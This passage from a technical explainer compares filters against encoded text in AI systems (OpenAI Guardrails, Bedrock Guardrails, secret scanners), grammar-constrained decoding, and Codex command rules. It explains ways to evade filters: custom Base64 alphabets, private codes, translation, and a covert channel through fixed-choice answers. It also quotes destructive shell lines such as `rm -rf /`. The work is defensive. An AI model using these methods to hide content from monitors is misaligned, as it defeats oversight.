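In version 8.26, decoding is off unless the user sets a depth, and Kali Linux, which distributes the tool, lists the same default of zero. This default is slightly odd, since the feature "only minimally increases scan times", according to the documentation. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes an option in another scanner that decodes one layer, also only on request. TruffleHog decodes Base64 and several other formats automatically. Leon, who works for the company behind TruffleHog, writes in *Secret Scanning Encoded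 and Archived Data* that its makers find "lots of secrets this way". Leon gives no number, but this is at least a report from real files.

Mondoo and TruffleHog can also unpack compressed files, which removes the natural limit on size because a small compressed file can expand into a huge one. KeyHog, a smaller scanner, sets explicit limits of 1,000 decoded pieces and 64 megabytes of decoded data for each starting text, and it also has a time limit.

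### OpenAI's option for personal data

At least one filter made for AI systems also decodes text and rescans it. OpenAI's Guardrails library has a check for personal data such as e-mail addresses and card numbers. According to OpenAI's *Contains PII*, turning on the setting `detect_encoded_pii` makes the check decode Base64, percent-encoded and hexadecimal pieces and run its patterns on the results. In the documentation's example, it replaces `am9obkBleGFtcGxlLmNvbQ==`, which decodes to john@example.com, with the label `<EMAIL_ADDRESS_ENCODED>`.

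The setting is off by default in both the Python and TypeScript versions of the library. OpenAI describes one round of decoding followed by a new scan, and lists no setting for decoding depth. If the library does no more than that, it would miss an address under two layers of Base64, while Gitleaks with a depth of two could decode it. The check also covers only personal data, so it wouldn't stop an encoded request for something a policy forbids.

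### Amazon checks the answer instead

AWS chose not to fully decode inputs in Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives two reasons: the computation required, and false positives on product codes, technical documents and program code that happen to look encoded. Instead, the filter passes encoded text to the model and checks the answer. If the model decodes a forbidden question and answers it in plain English, the output filter can check that answer without information about the encoding.

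Two other measures support this one. A trained filter blocks prompts that ask the model to reply in encoded text. Customers with strict requirements can also make encoded text a denied topic, using samples in Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code.

AWS and Gitleaks seem to contradict each other about how much compute it takes to check decoded text, and neither gives measurements. They may both be right, because running a regex over decoded text takes very little compute, whereas a guardrail that judges meaning would have to run a trained model on every decoded piece.

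False positives are less of a problem for a filter that decodes text and then looks for something specific, because a product code that happens to be decodable will almost never decode to "secret" or a valid card number. They are much more of a problem for a filter that treats all encoded text as suspicious, or one that uses a trained model to judge decoded gibberish.

Checking the model's answer also misses some cases. For example, a bare "yes" can't be understood without the question. The model may instead follow an encoded instruction by calling a tool without writing an answer, and then a check on the tool call would have to catch it.

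The tools in this table differ mainly in what they decode and how often:

| Tool | What it does with encoded text | Layers | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARA | Searches for the three Base64 forms of a string | 1 | No, the author of a rule asks for it |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Decodes and rescans for personal data | 1 described | No |
| Mondoo | Decodes and rescans for passwords and keys | 1 | No |
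| Gitleaks 8.26 | Decodes and rescans for passwords and keys | As many as the user allows | No |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Passes it to the model and checks the answer | Any that the model can read | Yes, once a customer has set up output filters |

### Codes that are not on the list

A decoder can only undo encodings that its author thought of, so a small change is enough to defeat it. For example, Base64 is just as easy to use with its 64 characters in a different order, and there are about 10<sup>89</sup> possible orders. YARA lets the author of a rule supply a custom alphabet, but this helps only when the alphabet is already known, as when a researcher has worked out which one a piece of malware uses.

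People can also agree on a private code during a conversation, for example by letting the name of each fruit stand for some other word. This is a very simple finite-state translation, so a regex could match the coded text if its author had the list of substitutions. As in the theorem about recipients who can decode a permitted text, the filter lacks this list, unless it reads the whole conversation and finds it there.

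Translation into another language is harder to filter than an encoding, because no fixed table reverses it. A developer can add "Geheimnis" and "segredo" to a list of words for "secret", but a sentence has many translations, and each can be reworded. Amazon's method of checking the answer still works if the user writes in Portuguese and the model replies in English. If the reply is also in Portuguese, the output filter needs to understand Portuguese.

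## Using a grammar to permit rather than to block

Decoders and lists of forbidden words miss whatever their developers left out. If a program receives the model's output, the developer can avoid this problem by describing what is permitted and rejecting everything else. Many AI systems already use context-free grammars this way to make a model write valid JSON, SQL or program code.

If a text matches no pattern because nobody foresaw it, a blocking filter passes it and a permitting filter rejects it. For example, if a field may contain only "yes", "no" or "unsure", a permitting filter rejects the hexadecimal form of "umbrella", its Base64 form and its Portuguese translation, all without a decoder. The developer's oversights therefore cause false positives, which users complain about, instead of misses, which may go unnoticed.

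### Ruling out tokens one at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In grammar-constrained generation, before the software picks a token, a program follows the text so far with a stack machine built from the grammar, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, and gives all the others a probability of zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion so that they total 100%. If the only two valid tokens had probabilities of 50% and 20%, they now have 71% and 29%.

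This small grammar describes a simplified form of JSON, in which every object has exactly one field (the quotation marks are part of the text):

```
<object> ::= {<string>:<value>}
<value>  ::= <string> | <object>
<string> ::= "clue" | "text" | "rain"
```

A value can be another object, so there is no limit on nesting depth. Suppose the model's vocabulary consists of the three strings, the tokens `{`, `}`, `}}` and `:`, and a token that ends the text. The stack holds everything that must still come:

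| Text so far | Stack, top first | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `<object>` | `{` |
| `{` | `<string>` `:` `<value>` `}` | any string |
| `{"clue"` | `:` `<value>` `}` | `:` |
| `{"clue":` | `<value>` `}` | any string, or `{` |
| `{"clue":{` | `<string>` `:` `<value>` `}` `}` | any string |
| `{"clue":{"text"` | `:` `<value>` `}` `}` | `:` |
| `{"clue":{"text":` | `<value>` `}` `}` | any string, or `{` |
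| `{"clue":{"text":"rain"` | `}` `}` | `}` or `}}` |
| `{"clue":{"text":"rain"}}` | (empty) | the end of the text |

When the model opens the nested object, the machine puts the rest of the inner object on top of the outer object's closing bracket. After "rain", two closing brackets are needed, so the model may write both with the single token `}}`. If the model had written `{"clue":"rain"`, only one would be needed, and the machine would permit `}` but not `}}`.

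Sometimes the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the colon after "clue". According to *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026), the grammar engine XGrammar can report the longest text that must come next, and other software can use that text to speed up the model.

### XGrammar

Real vocabularies are much larger. Llama 3.1's has about 128,000 tokens, and checking each one against the stack is slow. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a basic version of this check took 66 milliseconds per step, roughly ten times as long as an eight-billion-parameter Llama model takes to produce a token.

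XGrammar checks most tokens against the grammar in advance. At a given position in a rule, most tokens are either valid or invalid regardless of what is deeper in the stack. For example, a colon is always invalid right after `{`. XGrammar stores these results in a table. The rest of the stack matters only for tokens that run past the end of the current rule, such as `}}`. With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, there are 1,134 of these tokens, which XGrammar reduces to 120 by working out beforehand what can follow each rule.

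With these and other improvements, a step takes 0.018 milliseconds. XGrammar also runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so it adds almost no delay. The Llama model took 6.3 milliseconds per token on a JSON task with or without it. XGrammar raised the share of valid function calls from 62% to 100%, and of valid XML from 80% to 100%. These figures measure only syntax, though Dong and colleagues call them accuracy.

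Many JSON formats don't need the stack. A schema, which lists the fields of a JSON object and the type of each, often fixes the nesting depth in advance. Dong and colleagues note that such schemas can be converted to regexes. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) says that the tool Outlines compiles these schemas into finite automata.

### Newer engines

AI agents make grammars slower to prepare, because one request may offer hundreds of tools, each with its own format. XGrammar took more than a second to prepare the grammar for such a request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut this to about 10 milliseconds by preparing parts of the grammar only when the model reaches them and reusing parts that different grammars share.

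XGrammar-2 can also leave ordinary text unconstrained while a finite automaton scans for a tag that opens a tool call. The grammar for that tool then applies until the call is complete. In tests with function calls, the total delay stayed within 6% of unconstrained generation.

Delays can be larger in other tests. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) reports that XGrammar reduced the output of a small Qwen model by 10% to 15% when the model handled 32 requests at once. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) tested XGrammar-2 on harder grammars, including one for Bython, a variant of Python that marks blocks of code with braces. The table gives the average time in seconds that a three-billion-parameter Llama model took per answer.

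| | JSON | C++ | Bython |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 3.42 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| XGrammar-2 | 3.60 | 2.14 | 12.55 |
| XGrammar-2 with CFGzip | 3.52 | 1.47 | 1.76 |

The delay grows when a server handles several requests together, because all of them wait for the slowest. With 16 requests at once, XGrammar-2 had not finished the Bython test after 24 hours. Sullivan and Koller's program, CFGzip, groups tokens that are interchangeable under the grammar, so the engine has to check only one from each group. For C++, the Llama model's 128,000 tokens form about 3,100 groups.

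*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking tokens one by one. It proves that the stacks on which a given token is valid form a regular language. In the example above, `}}` is valid exactly when the top two items on the stack are closing brackets. A finite automaton can therefore read the stack once and look up the complete list of permitted tokens. This took about 2.5 microseconds per step for Java, Go, SQL and JSON, and was up to 700 times faster than the best competing engine. Preparing a complex grammar can take a long time, but users can share the result.

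All this assumes the developer has the grammar before the model starts writing. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) deals with grammars that gain new rules partway through an answer.

### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order. The text so far has gaps, so the engine can't keep a stack for it.

Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, ask instead whether any way of filling the gaps would give a valid text. Take the small JSON grammar again, and let `_` stand for a gap of any length:

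- `{"clue":_"rain"}}` can still become valid, for example with `{"text":` in the gap.
- `{"clue":"rain"_}}` can't, because only one bracket is open after "rain".

The texts that can result from filling the gaps form a regular language, since each consists of the same fixed pieces in the same order with anything in between. Those that the grammar allows form a context-free language, and a program can always decide whether such a language is empty. If it is, the program rejects the token the model just proposed.

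If the program rejects too many proposals in a row, it fills the remaining gaps itself with valid text. On JSON tasks, every output had valid syntax, and the share of correct answers rose by up to 7 percentage points. The median delay was 0.1 seconds per answer. But the text the program fills in is often valid without being useful. One model's share of valid C++ programs rose from 11% to 99.2%, while its share of working programs rose only from 3.7% to 5.2%.

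The method also ignores how many blanks are left. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C++ loop that starts with `for (`, followed by one blank and a closing bracket. The loop needs two semicolons between the brackets, and these usually take two tokens, but the method accepts the closing bracket because it assumes the gap can hold any amount of text.

Their own program temporarily fills the blanks with the model's current guesses and passes the result to an ordinary parser. In a preliminary test on C++ programs that could still be completed, at least one of ten sets of guesses was valid about 98% of the time. The finished program produced valid syntax in nearly every case.

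### Checking finished tool calls and commands

A developer who can't control how a model generates text can still parse its tool calls before they run and reject any that don't fit the tool's schema.

This check is useful even after grammar-constrained generation, because the grammar only ensures that the text so far can be completed into a valid answer. Sullivan and Koller stopped every answer at 500 tokens, and an answer cut off there is usually invalid. One Qwen model produced valid JSON 96.9% of the time with the grammar and 100% of the time without it.

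Shell commands, which tell a computer's operating system what to do, are harder to check because one line can contain several of them. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how its coding agent, Codex, decides which commands may run outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. A rule lists the words that a command has to start with. For example, this pattern covers two commands that display proposed code changes on GitHub:

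`["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`

A rule can allow a command, ask the user first or forbid the command, and if several rules match, the strictest applies.

Now take `git add . && rm -rf /`, which adds files to a project and then tries to delete everything on the computer. A rule that looked only at the start would treat it as a harmless `git add`. Codex handles such lines in one of two ways:

1. If the line contains only plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex parses it, splits it into separate commands and checks each one. Here a rule that allows `git add` doesn't cover `rm -rf /`, so Codex won't run the line automatically.
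2. If the line contains anything more complicated, such as a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a command inside another command, Codex doesn't interpret it. It treats the whole line as a single command, which the rule for `git add` doesn't match.

The full shell language has nesting, but the lines that Codex splits have none, so a finite automaton could recognize them. This restriction follows the LangSec advice to keep the input simple. Codex only has to parse a few plain forms the same way the shell does.

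The protection depends on what happens when no rule matches. According to OpenAI's description of the matching, a rule that forbids `rm` wouldn't apply to a script containing `rm -rf $HOME`, because Codex doesn't split scripts that contain variables into separate commands. Such a script is safe only if the sandbox limits what it can do or somebody has to approve it. A developer who allowed everything that starts with `bash -lc`, the usual way to run a script, would remove that protection.

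OpenAI (2026) describes its own use of Codex and lists rules that allow a few read-only commands. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox that the rules don't cover, a second AI agent can approve the request if it is low-risk.

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a parser that takes the command name from each part of a line and requires all the names to pass. It skips any part that begins with a keyword such as `if` or `for`, so it checks no command name there. Codex is more cautious here because it never splits a script that contains a loop or a condition.

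### The free-text gap

In the JSON example, the model could choose from only three strings. Real formats usually have fields for free text, where a grammar restricts very little. Dong and colleagues point out that nearly all tokens are valid inside a JSON string. The reply `{"hint":"umbrella"}` fits an ordinary schema, and it would still fit if the answer were encoded in Base64 or reworded as a description. A conversation is entirely free text, so a grammar for it would have to permit almost anything.

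A developer can close part of this gap by replacing free text with a fixed list of values. The crossword site's editor could write eight hints in advance and let the assistant return only a number from 1 to 8. This leaves no room in the output for a disguised answer, but it makes the assistant much less flexible.

Even a fixed list lets some information through. Choosing one of eight values conveys as much as three yes-or-no answers, so an assistant that shared a code with the player could spell out "umbrella" in fourteen replies instead of forty. Limiting the number of replies or shortening the list would help.

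Fixed lists also work for destinations. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* shows a setting that marks each website address as allowed or denied, and it applies to every program a command starts. The check happens when the program tries to connect, so disguising the address in the command makes no difference.

Tighter grammars can also make answers more accurate. In tests by Li and colleagues, who developed the method for classifying stacks, a very small Gemma model gave exactly the right JSON object in 29.3% of cases with a general JSON grammar and in 56.6% with a grammar made from each task's own schema. *Decode-Time Grammars* reports a more extreme case, in which a small model wrote code for graphics chips. All eight programs compiled when the grammar restricted the names the code could use, and none of eight compiled when the model could use any name.

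### Well-formed and still wrong

A valid command such as `rm -rf /` can do harm. Read-only commands carry less risk, but one that displays a program's log may reveal a password stored there. A model can also choose a permitted value at the wrong time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a schema fixes the shape of an output but not the intent behind it.

A program can follow a grammar and still do the wrong thing, as the Bython test shows. With the grammar, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote valid programs 72% of the time, up from 13%. Working programs rose from 10.8% to 46.9%, but about a quarter of all its answers with the grammar were valid programs that failed their tests.

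A permitting filter therefore works best when every permitted output is acceptable. If the harm depends on who asks or what happened before, the developer needs another check, such as a limit on which records the tool can reach.

### Do strict grammars make answers worse?

Several groups have found that models reason less well when they have to answer in a strict format, but disagree about whether the loss comes from asking for the format in the prompt or from the grammar itself.

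Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the prompt. They gave six open models problems in math, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the grammar accounted for only 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points in math when a grammar enforced XML.

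*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) also found that the request alone had a small effect, at most 5.2 points on a set of math problems.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that under certain conditions a grammar can't lower accuracy. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and is about to answer. It gives the right answer a probability of 30%, wrong answers in a valid form 30%, and invalid text 40%. The grammar removes the invalid text, and the right answer rises to 50%. This works because the grammar divides the right answer's probability by the total probability of valid text, which is never greater than one. In the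 paper's experiments, limiting answers to valid values gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%.

The proof assumes that the right answer fits the grammar and that the reasoning is already fixed. A grammar that also controls the reasoning can lead the model to a worse answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this especially affects small models, which may need to write down intermediate steps that a rigid schema leaves little room for.

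Scoring also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so removing invalid text can only help. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from a badly formatted reply, so the unconstrained model gets credit for some answers that a receiving program would reject. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but they probably don't explain why one model lost 25 points and another lost 1. *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises developers to compare accuracy with and without the grammar on the model they plan to use.

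Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason in ordinary text before writing the formatted answer. The reasoning is then free text again, so a permitting grammar protects the receiver only if the software passes on the formatted answer without the reasoning.
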